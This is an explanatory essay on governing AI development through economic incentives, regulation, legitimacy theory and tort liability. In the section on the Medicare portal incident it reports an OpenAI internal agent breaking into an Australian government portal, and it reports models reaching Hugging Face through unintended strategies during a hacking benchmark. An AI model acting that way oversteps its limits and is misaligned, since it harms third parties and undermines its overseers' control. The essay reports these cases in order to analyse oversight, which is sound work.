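# Economic, legal and political tools for governing the development and deployment of AI systems

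## Why AI developers may take too little care, and where rules can act

AI governance is the set of rules, incentives and institutions that a society uses to influence how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns ordinary products, such as software that ranks job applicants or reads X-rays. A newer part concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which can write software, search the web and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The company that trains such a model is its developer. A company or public body that uses it in a product or an office is a deployer, and one firm can be both.

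Developers have their own reasons to be careful, since a model that misbehaves is a poor product and an accident can drive away customers and bring lawsuits. The argument for outside rules is that a company weighing only its own gains and losses will often take less care than everyone affected would choose if they decided together. The size of the gap depends on who bears the harm, who knows about the danger and what rivals are doing. A rule can help only where someone outside the company can observe or stop what it is doing, so the stages of a model's life are the natural place to begin.

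### From chips to withdrawal

| Stage | Who decides | What an outsider can observe | What an outsider could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Developer, chip makers, cloud companies that rent out computing power | Orders, shipments, new buildings, demand for electricity | A government can block a sale or an export |
| Training | Developer | Electricity use; a cloud company also sees how much computing a customer buys | A government could require permission for large training runs; a cloud company could refuse service |
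| Testing | Developer, sometimes with testers it invites | Whatever the developer publishes | Little, unless a law makes later steps depend on the results |
| Use inside the company | Developer | Almost nothing, until the model touches someone else's computers | Little, without inspectors who have access |
| Release | Developer | The product and the documents that come with it | A government could delay or forbid it |
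| Use by others | Deployers and their customers | Complaints, accidents, court cases | Courts and regulators can act against users; the developer can close accounts |
| Modification | Customers, or anyone who holds a copy | Little, if it happens on private machines | The developer, if it still hosts the model |
| Withdrawal | Developer, for a model it hosts | The service ends | A court or regulator could order it |

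A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called its weights. The last three rows depend heavily on whether the developer publishes the weights when it releases the model. If the developer keeps them on its own computers and sells access over the internet, it can watch for misuse and switch the model off. If it publishes them, anyone can copy them and train them further, perhaps to strip out the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

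Outsiders can most easily observe the stages near the start and end of the table, because chips are physical goods and customers complain. From training until release, outsiders depend mostly on what the developer chooses to tell them.

### The Medicare portal incident

Outsiders see less of how AI companies use their systems internally than of any other stage, but one case from 2026 is unusually well documented. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had set an internal agent (an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by operating software itself) to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics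 portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI normally puts on models it sells.

Nobody in Canberra noticed the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there first saw the email the next afternoon, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

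The damage was small. OpenAI told the agency that its model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file, but that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted that the direct implications were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said the events happened during "internal training and evaluation".

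A more serious case had come to light earlier. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, described how a combination of OpenAI models, including an internal prototype, had accessed Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share their work. OpenAI had given the models a benchmark of their maximum hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* ranks this as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models, and attributes it mainly to a highly capable internal research model. The models had resorted to unintended strategies to solve hard tasks.

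Both cases show that a model can harm third parties before its developer has sold it to anyone, though neither was close to a catastrophe.

### Externalities, missing information and competition

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who took no part in the decision. Services Australia had no say in how OpenAI trained its agents, yet its staff had to investigate the hole and close it, and the government set up a taskforce and a review. A developer that counts only its own losses will leave such costs out. Likewise, a company that pays for research that makes everybody's models safer collects only part of the benefit. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) applies the idea to extinction risks, quoting Jason Matheny, who described them as market failures because an individual who invests in reducing them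 gets no perceptible benefit in return.

The second reason is the information gap. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet observed in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* that AI developers see most clearly what their models can do and how they behave. Customers, insurers and officials therefore find it hard to tell a careful company from a careless one. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without the company's own email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

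Even the developer may not know what its own records show. For some weeks OpenAI seems to have held the records of the break-in without knowing what was in them. If an official had asked in early July whether OpenAI's agents had broken into any Australian government website, the company might well have honestly said no. Searching the records is expensive. By early October the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for similar events, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. A company that expects bad news from such a search, and no penalty for failing to do it, has a reason to put it off.

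Competition is the third reason, since a rival may release first while a developer is still testing. Critch and Krueger list unsafe development races among the social conditions that could lead to disaster, and call for measures that weaken the incentive for competing teams to take unacceptable risks. They add that if researchers find better ways to make a single AI system obey its user, companies may become more willing to deploy powerful systems, and the race may speed up. Technical progress on safety does not remove the incentive problem, and could make it worse.

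The Australian documents do not show that haste caused the Medicare breach. The case provides strong evidence about externality and information but almost none about competition. The argument about competition is mostly theoretical, and a small example makes it easier to examine.

### Two companies and a costly test

Suppose companies A and B are each about to release a model, and each expects a profit of 10. A thorough safety test costs 1. If only one company tests, it reaches the market late and loses sales worth 2 to its rival. Each untested model might also cause an accident that would frighten customers away from the whole industry. This risk reduces both companies' expected profits by 2 per untested model, whichever company released it. The first number in each cell is A's profit, and the second is B's.

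| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 9, 9 | 5, 10 |
| **A skips** | 10, 5 | 6, 6 |

If B tests, A earns 9 by testing and 10 by skipping. If B skips, A earns 5 by testing and 6 by skipping. A therefore earns more by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both skip and earn 6, although each would earn 9 if both tested.

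Letters show what drives it. Write *c* for the cost of the test, *s* for the sales that move to a company that skips alone, and *d* for the expected loss that one untested model inflicts on each company. Skipping is the better choice, whatever the rival does, when *d* < *c* + *s*. Both companies prefer that both test when 2*d* > *c*. The trap exists when both conditions hold:

*c*/2 < *d* < *c* + *s*

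With *c* = 1 and no sales at stake, the two companies are trapped only if *d* lies between 0.5 and 1. With *s* = 2, the range runs from 0.5 to 3. Competition makes the range much wider, but the trap exists even without it because each company ignores the loss it inflicts on the other.

The table leaves out harm to the public. Suppose that *d* is only 0.4, but each untested model also causes outsiders an expected harm of 5. Each company then earns 9.2 if both skip testing and 9 if both test, so they are better off skipping. Yet each test would cost 1 and prevent losses of 5.8. An agreement between the companies would solve the problem in the table, where both gain if both test, but in this case neither would want to sign an agreement to test.

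Perhaps the example's most important assumption is that customers do not care who tested, and this can fail. If customers punish an untested model so that its maker loses a further 2 from the original numbers, a company gets 8 by skipping tests when its rival tests, less than the 9 it gets by testing. When its rival skips, it gets 4 by skipping too and 5 by testing. Both companies therefore test without a law. This happens in markets where buyers can see quality and are themselves the people at risk. Both conditions are doubtful for frontier models. Buyers cannot easily check a developer's tests, and those harmed may not be buyers. Services Australia was harmed as the owner of a website, by an agent that was not for sale.

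The example also assumes a single round. If the companies meet repeatedly, each can threaten to stop testing permanently if the other skips it. A company that skips testing then gains 1 in that round but loses 3 in every later one, so it does better to keep testing if it values the next round at least a quarter as much as the present one. This works only if each company can see whether the other tested and there are later rounds. If a company believes that whoever builds a very powerful system first will keep the lead permanently, it has little reason to fear retaliation.

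Finally, the test has to work. If it prevents only a tenth of the expected loss, it saves the two companies 0.4 between them and costs 1, so they may be right to skip it. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues raise this objection to regulation generally in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They ask whether compliance with a proposed rule is feasible, and whether it would materially reduce the harm at a reasonable cost. As a warning, they cite the events of 2010, when advances in synthetic biology led to fears of home-made pandemics and calls for urgent controls, but the feared disasters did not arrive. The incidents of 2026 weaken that comparison for hacking, where harm to third parties is now on record, but they don't show whether the tests work.

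### Prices, prohibitions and the right to decide

The ways out of the trap fall into three groups. *Economic tools* change what a choice costs. In the original example, any charge above 1 on an untested model makes testing the better choice for both companies, whether the charge is court damages, a higher insurance premium or a tax. *Legal tools* require or forbid certain choices. For example, a company may have to disclose its test results, submit to an audit or obtain approval before release. A ban on untested models leaves only the top left cell of the table, where both companies test.

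Economic tools, like legal ones, usually need a statute, but they let a company pay to continue an activity, as a tax does. A prohibition requires the company to stop, although if the fine for breaking it is too small, the effect is much the same as a tax.

*Political tools* determine who may decide and how they are held accountable. Somebody has to choose which tests count and how much weight to give the harm to outsiders (the 5 in the example), and engineers can't get that number by examining a model. Elections, public deliberation, and agencies that answer to courts and parliaments are ways of giving someone legitimacy, meaning the right to make binding decisions for others.

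Real schemes mix all of these. Information Age reported that the plan the Australian government announced on 10 November 2026 includes a dedicated regulator, significant penalties, independent checks by the country's AI Safety Institute and rapid notification of incidents. A government review also suggested a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model they developed. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, balances the tools differently. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes it as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies gain powers to verify their claims. The textbook categories overlap in practice, as Guha and colleagues also found. For example, a register that companies must join before they may operate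 a model, with penalties for those who stay out, is nearly a licence.

### Before the harm or after it

Tools in the three families also differ in when they act. *Ex ante* tools, such as licences, mandatory tests and taxes on risky training, apply before harm occurs, while *ex post* tools, such as lawsuits and prosecutions, apply afterwards. *Ex post* tools can also help prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay later has a reason to take care now.

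Acting after harm occurs is easier for officials, because they need not predict which models will cause it, and harmless projects can go ahead undisturbed. But someone has to discover the harm and trace it to its source. In the example, a penalty of just over 1 is enough if every untested model is discovered, but it must exceed 4 if only one in four is. Kwon's admission about the Medicare breach suggests that the chance of detection can be low. The company must also still have enough money to pay the penalty. Critch and Krueger note that society usually corrects premature deployments through experience, but that nobody can learn from an error that ends in extinction.

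Acting beforehand avoids these difficulties but creates another. Ziosi describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while late ones may leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring companies to produce evidence that later rules can be based on.

An early rule can also apply at the wrong stage. Requiring a licence to release a model would not have stopped the agent in the Medicare portal or the research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion, because both were still in use only inside OpenAI. Lawmakers might naturally choose such a rule because release is when the public first gets access to a model.

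## What makes oversight legitimate

Whoever sets the rules for AI companies makes decisions that bind people who may disagree. A body has legitimacy on a given matter when it is entitled to make and enforce such decisions.

Besides this normative sense, legitimacy has a descriptive sense, in which a regime is legitimate if the people under it believe that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces this sense to the German sociologist Max Weber. A regime can be legitimate in one sense but not the other, as when a government wins everybody's acceptance by controlling the news, or a fairly elected council loses everybody's trust. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses the descriptive sense and argues that regulators should aim for public recognition as well as safety, because cooperation and lasting policy depend on that recognition. This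 seems right as a prediction about whether people will obey, but it doesn't settle whether they should.

Legitimacy also differs from four things that often accompany it.

- **Legality** is acting within the law. Australia's elected government had every right to run a benefits system, but its "Robodebt" scheme sent out thousands of automated debt notices based on an averaging rule it had no business applying. Conversely, a dictator's decrees may all be valid under a constitution the dictator wrote.
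- **Effectiveness** is getting results. Abiri points out that social media platforms greatly widened people's access to an audience, yet the public still asked why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech.
- **Expertise** is knowing more than others. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) asks why Magistrate Smith, and not Joe, may decide someone's bail conditions. Joe might well be the better judge of character, but he does not hold the office.
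- **Popularity** is being liked. An unpopular minister keeps the powers of the office until someone removes them.

Legitimate institutions can also be unjust, as the philosopher John Rawls held. This is why people who lose a vote can think the law is wrong and still accept that it binds them.

### By the people, for the people

Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, observed that Abraham Lincoln's phrase "government by the people, for the people" contains two separate justifications. Under *input legitimacy* ("by the people"), a decision binds because it expresses the preferences of those it binds. Under *output legitimacy* ("for the people"), a decision binds because it serves their common interest, usually by solving a problem, such as the skipped safety test, that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot.

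Input and output arguments each have an obvious weakness. A majority can vote to harm a minority, so Scharpf thinks input arguments work only where citizens share enough of a common identity to care about the people they outvote. Output arguments seem to justify any competent dictator, and some of Scharpf's colleagues complained that he had distorted democracy by ranking results alongside participation. He responded by putting output first, arguing that solving shared problems is the basic reason for having a government. But his idea of output includes protection against abuse through independent courts, individual rights, and officials who must answer to voters, so a dictator who gets results would still fall short.

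Scharpf worried that the German central bank could affect unemployment in France when it set interest rates, though nobody there had authorised it to do so. AI raises much the same concern. OpenAI's agent broke into a website belonging to Australians, who have no vote on the American rules that govern OpenAI.

Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge the daily work of governing, between the vote and the result, by four standards: accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to civil society. They report that scholars often let input and output compensate for each other, so that good results make up for low participation, or public approval makes up for poor results. Good procedure cannot make up for a lack of either, but bad procedure can discredit both. Critics object that a focus on process may crowd out attention to input and output. For example,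 a regulator could hold exemplary hearings and still prevent no harm. Schmidt and Wood largely accept this objection but defend the concept as a way to find faults inside complicated institutions.

### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that an authority is legitimate over you if you are likely to act better on the reasons you already have by following its orders than by judging for yourself. Its order then replaces your own weighing of the matter, within limits. For instance, a hospital has good reason to avoid diagnostic software that misses tumours, but may be unable to test it. If an agency can, the hospital serves its patients better by using only software the agency approves. This gives the agency legitimate authority over the choice of software, but not over matters the hospital understands better.

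Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that this test does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. In the hospital example, if a private laboratory tested software better than the agency did, Raz's test would seem to let the laboratory give orders, although nobody had appointed it. A defender of Raz can reply that people also have reason to treat one another as equals, and so to settle some matters together, which a self-appointed laboratory prevents them from doing. This reply answers the objection by building democracy into the test, and it keeps Raz's most useful idea for AI policy, that a rule which helps nobody act better has a weak claim to obedience.

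Raz's test is also hard to apply, because it requires people to know who the better judge is. Peter notes in *Political authority and expertise* that political decisions are so complex that claims to expertise are often validly contested. Specialists disagree, for example, about how dangerous frontier AI models are.

### An equal say

Democratic theories concern how people who disagree can make a decision without some of them ruling the rest. Viehoff defends an egalitarian version in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, arguing that if each citizen has an equal say, those who obey the outcome are not submitting to a superior.

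One objection is that people with an equal say can decide foolishly. The usual answer is that a mistaken decision can still be binding, and that the losers keep their votes and can try to reverse it. That answer is weaker for irreversible harms, because a later vote may come too late. Another objection is that almost nobody votes for the head of a technical agency. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni, in *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, cite Scharpf's observation that every advanced democracy delegates a great deal, with good justification, to constitutional courts, central banks, prosecutors and technical administrators. Delegation is compatible with an equal say if elected lawmakers define the powers they delegate and can take them back.

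### Power exercised through AI

Most of these theories were developed for states. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) extends the demand for justification to anyone who uses AI to exercise power over others by affecting how their lives go, what options they have, or what they believe and want. This power varies in degree, scope (how much of a person's life it touches) and concentration (how many people are subject to the same power-holder). A company that decides which requests its chatbot will refuse has little power over any one user but may have a lot over a population.

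In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) asks three questions about power of this kind: what it is used for, how it is used, and who has the right to use it. (He reserves "legitimacy" for the second and calls the third "authority", so his terms are narrower than the ones used above.) His main claim is that when the stakes are high and power is used to govern, the community must be able to tell whether the answers are satisfactory. Suppose a town picks 100 special litter constables by a secret computerised draw and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up some rubbish. The constable can't prove the appointment, and you can't check it. Lazar concludes that the town has tried and failed to create an authority.

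Those who govern through AI owe the public an explanation that a reasonably competent citizen could use. They must disclose the rules they applied, the evidence they relied on and who was responsible, but they need not explain the mathematics inside the model.

The public has to judge a regulator of frontier models largely by its reasons, because a regulator that claims to have prevented a catastrophe can rarely prove it by results. Many people would object that results matter more than explanations, and that a patient would sensibly prefer a mysterious treatment that works to a well-understood one that works less well. Lazar replies that medicine is special because doctors can run trials, patients usually have grounds to trust them, and both want the same outcome. None of this holds when software predicts that a defendant will reoffend and the judge keeps the defendant in jail, because nobody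 will ever learn whether the prediction was right. Regulating frontier models is more like this case than like medicine.

Companies could also defend themselves by saying that users agreed to their terms of service. Lazar doubts that such consent counts for much when the alternative is to give up digital life altogether, and adds that one person's consent can burden others. For example, Services Australia had not agreed to let OpenAI's agent into its portal.

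### The technical and democratic deficits

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) finds that current AI rules fall short in two ways. One is the *technical deficit*, a lack of detail about what a system must do. Canada's toy rules, by contrast, specify that a soft toy fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. AI developers have no comparable test for whether a model is "robust" or "explainable", and legislatures find it hard to write one.

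Governments have therefore turned to private standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose committees consist mostly of engineers employed by the companies that will adopt the standards. This creates the *democratic deficit*, in which private actors who answer to no electorate make political choices. To read ISO's fourteen AI standards in 2022, Hadfield and Clark had to pay about $2,500 and agree not to share them. In 2024, the European Court of Justice ruled that European standards must be free to read if EU law relies on them. These private standards still leave much of the technical detail to each company, so the public gives up control without getting precise rules in return.

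Hadfield and Clark object to private bodies settling such questions at all, so free access and better-balanced committees would not satisfy them. They contrast AI with the steamboat boilers of the 1830s, for which a private institute wrote safety standards. Everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, but people disagree about what counts as unfair discrimination by a hiring system, so a committee that picks a statistical measure of bias takes a side. The contrast is slightly overstated, since even a boiler standard settles how much passengers must pay for safety, but it correctly draws attention to how much disagreement about values a technical choice can hide.

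Oversight can lack expertise or political control, and fixing one problem can worsen the other. If lawmakers leave the details to industry, they gain expertise but lose control. Lawmakers who write the details themselves may choose something that is easy to measure but tracks the danger poorly. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. This threshold is clear and elected politicians approved it, but the amount of computation used in training is only a proxy for what a model can do.

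The trade-off is not inevitable, though. China's standards body has issued precise tests, under which a generative AI service must refuse at least 95% of sampled questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. Hadfield and Clark do not regard the Chinese system as democratic, and they say that the tests' effects on quality and cost remain unknown. So a state can write detailed technical rules without democracy or delegating the work to industry, but the rules may still turn out to be useless. A democratic government can also hire its own experts, as Britain did when it set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to provide publicly accountable evaluations. That eases both deficits, but the government must compete with AI companies for staff.

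Hadfield and Clark propose a market of private regulators that government would license and audit. Clark works for Anthropic, a developer that such a scheme could cover, so the proposal deserves careful scrutiny, but his employment does not undermine their account of the problem.

### Six questions to ask of any overseer

No single theory settles who should oversee AI, but together they suggest what to ask.

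| Question | Where it comes from | What a good answer looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the body? | Equal-say theories; Lazar on who may decide | An elected legislature defined its powers and can withdraw them |
| Who is represented? | Scharpf on people affected by decisions made elsewhere | People who could be harmed have a voice, even if they are not customers or citizens |
| Does it give reasons? | Lazar on the duty to explain | A competent citizen, or a representative with access to secrets, can follow them |
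| Can people contest its decisions? | Schmidt and Wood on accountability | Someone outside the body can overturn a decision |
| Is it independent of those it oversees? | Scharpf on serving the common interest over special interests | The companies do not choose its members or control its budget |
| Is it competent? | Raz; Hadfield and Clark on the technical deficit | Its rules reduce the danger they are aimed at |

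*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) grades governance arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing, and counts accountability as strained if the overseer relies on self-reporting for its information. Australia's oversight of OpenAI in the summer of 2026 would have been graded strained at best, since the government learned of the Medicare breach from the company's own email.

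Doing well on one test of legitimacy does not always make up for doing badly on another. If Schmidt and Wood are right, giving reasons and allowing appeals cannot replace authorisation or competence. It also seems doubtful that public approval can make up for poor results where an accident could be catastrophic, because an ineffective rule leaves both the people who approved it and foreigners who had no say in it exposed to the danger.

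### Three invented cases

**An expert agency with secret criteria.** A parliament creates an agency, staffs it with excellent scientists and lets it block the release of any model. The agency tells each company only "approved" or "refused". It has a clear mandate, but outsiders can't check whether it is independent, treats companies alike or uses good tests. A company that wants to appeal doesn't know what reasons it has to rebut.

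The agency may have a decent excuse for not publishing its test questions, since companies could train their models to pass them and attackers might learn from some of them. Lazar answers a similar argument about military secrets by requiring explanations to elected representatives in a secure setting. The secrecy is a serious defect, but the agency could fix it fairly easily in the same way. It could publish the level of danger it will not accept and the kinds of evidence it considers, and show the questions themselves only to a parliamentary committee and a judge.

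Suppose that after months of public debate, an elected legislature forbids any model with more than 100 billion weights. Developers respond by training smaller models for longer on more data, and these are just as capable. The law is ineffective, even though the lawmakers had authority, gave reasons and must face voters again.

On an equal-say view, the numerical limit binds companies until the legislature changes it, so a developer who finds it silly may campaign against it but not ignore it. On Raz's view, companies have little obligation to obey it, because following it helps nobody avoid harm. The equal-say view is safer in practice, because companies would be regulating themselves if each could disregard the rules it judged useless. But the legislature should let a competent body revise the number, within an aim set by the statute.

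Suppose an AI developer invites 200 of its users to join a citizens' panel and spend three weekends deciding what its model may do. The company pays for independent experts, publishes the panel's reasoning and follows every recommendation. This is more than most companies do, and the rules may be excellent, but the company chose the members, wrote the questions and can dissolve the panel whenever it likes. Users are also the wrong group to decide if the model mainly endangers other people.

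Abiri's discussion of Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about posts, applies here. Such procedures can make the use of power less arbitrary, but they do not justify the company having that power. An independent body could make the panel more representative by selecting it by lot, as organisers of citizens' assemblies often do, but authorisation would still have to come from outside the company. How much this matters depends on the subject. A company needs a public mandate to decide how much risk of a mass-casualty accident everybody else must bear, but not to ask its users how chatty its product should be.

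| | Secret agency | Useless limit | Company panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised? | Yes | Yes | Only by the company |
| Represents those affected? | Voters, through parliament | Voters | Some users |
| Gives reasons? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Open to challenge? | Barely | Yes, in elections and by repeal | Only if the company allows it |
| Independent? | Nobody can tell | Depends on lobbying | No |
| Competent? | Nobody can tell | No | Perhaps |

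### Why a poll is not a mandate

People sometimes appeal to public opinion instead of working through these questions. If most people want AI development to slow down, a regulator that slows it seems to have the public's permission.

In a hypothetical poll of 100 adults, 60 say that AI is developing too fast. Of those 60, 25 want a new national agency, 20 want larger damages in court and 15 want an international body. The other 40 adults want none of these. A clear majority favours slowing down, but only a quarter of the sample chose the agency, the most popular remedy. A politician who quoted only the first result could claim majority support for any of the three remedies.

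More detailed polling could show that most people would accept the agency, but it would not authorise the agency to act. Poll respondents only report an opinion, whereas voters who elect a legislature that passes a statute confer a power, set its limits and have a way to take it back. Poll respondents also cannot be held accountable for the consequences. And if 60% support were enough to authorise a regulator, it would have to be abolished if support fell to 45% the next month, perhaps just when it had made a necessary but unpopular decision.

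Polls are still evidence about legitimacy in the descriptive sense, because they indicate whether people are likely to accept a new authority. They can also refute a company's claim that the public is content, and they give elected representatives a reason to act. But the representatives must choose which body to create, what it may forbid and who can overrule it.

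## Liability for harm caused by AI systems

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Courts can apply much of existing liability law to AI without a new statute, because they already decide who pays when a lorry hits a cyclist or a boiler explodes. These cases belong to tort law, which covers wrongs between people even when they have no contract with each other, so it matters most to bystanders.

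### Negligence, defective products and strict liability

Suppose a company sends an AI agent to compare freight prices, and the agent breaks into a shipping line's booking system and wipes it. The shipping line sues the agent's developer.

A claimant who sues in *negligence* must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. Courts usually assess care narrowly. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth making in such a large car. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether the developer ran the usual tests but not whether it should have trained such a poorly understood system at all.

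In *product liability*, the shipping line must instead show that the product was defective. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, would apply this approach to AI. A summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee lists defective design, failure to warn and broken promises about the product among the grounds for a claim. Under the bill's text on Congress.wiki, a claimant alleging a design defect would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk. The shipping line might argue that the agent should have been designed to ask a human before deleting anything. This is close to a negligence argument, which also depends on whether a precaution was worth taking.

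Under *strict liability*, the developer pays for harm even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and can do great harm however carefully people carry them out, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI development as one of these activities. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, has drafted a model state law that would do this by statute. Under that law, a developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

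### How much care is enough

Some precautions cost more than the harm they prevent. The usual economic rule, which the legal economist Steven Shavell helped to formalise in the 1980s, is that a company should add precautions until the last dollar it spends prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. Let *x* be spending on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident and *L* the loss if it happens. The total cost to society is

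*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*

and, if each extra dollar of care does less good than the one before, this is lowest when −*p*′(*x*)*L* = 1. Here −*p*′(*x*) is the fall in the probability of an accident from one more dollar of care.

Strict liability makes a company pay for both its precautions and the harm it causes, so the level of care that costs the company least is also best for society. Negligence can lead to the same level of care if the court knows what that level is, because a company that takes less care must pay for its accidents and one that takes enough does not. But a careful company then has no reason to consider the risk that remains. Ten careful training runs may create twice as much remaining risk as five, and under negligence the developer pays for none of the resulting harm. Similarly, the driver in Weil's example can make as many pointless trips as he likes without being liable, as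 long as he is sober.

Courts rarely have the numbers to apply this formula, so they look at what others in the industry do. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary standards can acquire legal force this way. Their main precedent is a 1932 case in which an American court faulted a tugboat's operators for not carrying a working radio receiver, even though few tugs had one. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost without it. Customary practice is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. Kierans and colleagues conclude that a voluntary guide such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework could carry weight in court even though no law requires anyone to follow it.

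A plaintiff can cite a developer's failure to follow such a guide, and a developer that followed it can use that in its defence. If engineers from AI companies dominate the committee that wrote the guide, as they do at ISO, the industry partly sets the standard for judging its own negligence. In 2024 Anthropic proposed that a developer share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice and this contributed to the disaster. Weil objects that best practice in an immature field may not be good enough, and that a developer who knows this should sometimes wait.

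### A safeguard the company won't buy

Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. It saves society $500 million in expectation, so the company should buy it. But the company has only $10 billion in assets, and no court can collect more than that.

| | Expected loss without safeguard | Expected loss with safeguard | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
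| Society | $1,000 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Company under strict liability | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Company under negligence | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |

A company in this position is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. Under strict liability, it would not buy the safeguard, because it would spend $200 million to save $50 million. Negligence gives it a slightly stronger incentive, because buying the safeguard would free it from liability, assuming a court would consider it careless to go without one. But the company would still save only $100 million, half of what the safeguard costs.

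The company would need at least $40 billion in assets for the safeguard to be worth buying under strict liability, or $20 billion under negligence. Google and Meta are far richer than that, so liability would work for them in this example, but they too would be judgment-proof in a larger accident. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. If the same safeguard halved a 1% chance of a loss that size, it would be worth $80 billion to society but at most $5 billion to a company with $1 trillion to lose.

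### Four conditions for deterrence

Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, make the case for liability despite this problem. They point out that lawmakers need not agree in advance on how dangerous AI is, or on which precautions work. A company that thinks the danger is imaginary should expect to pay nothing, and one that takes it seriously can choose the cheapest way to reduce it. The argument depends on four premises:

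1. Someone can trace the harm to the defendant.
2. The defendant can pay.
3. A court survives to hear the case and can enforce its judgment.
4. Companies take more care when they expect to pay.

**Tracing the harm.** Weil and Arnold expect that courts will usually be able to attribute harm to a particular AI system, whereas damage from carbon emissions can't be attributed to a particular factory. The hacking cases of 2026 partly support this view, because investigators traced the intrusions to OpenAI. But according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against the company, OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. A victim with less technical skill might not have noticed the attack. Liability can also make detection harder by giving developers another reason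 to delay searching their own records.

Long supply chains also make liability harder to assign. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company's responsibility is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. Weil accepts that liability cannot address some harms at all. For instance, no particular person could sue over election interference, or over a model release that provoked a rival into rushing out a dangerous product.

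The safeguard example shows what happens when the liable party cannot pay for the harm. Insurance can increase the money available, but only up to a point. In a securities filing that plaintiffs quoted in November 2026, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power, and Congress responded in 1957 by capping operators' liability. Kierans and colleagues note that the cap speeds payment to victims but does not limit the harm itself. Weil rejects a cap for frontier AI because he wants liability to prevent catastrophes as well as compensate victims.

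Liability depends on a working court. Nobody can sue over human extinction, and smaller disasters could also stop the courts from functioning. Borders are a more ordinary obstacle. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. He did not sue, but his lawyers would have had to establish which country's courts and laws applied. Even a victim who wins at home may collect nothing if the developer's assets are in another country, so Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments.

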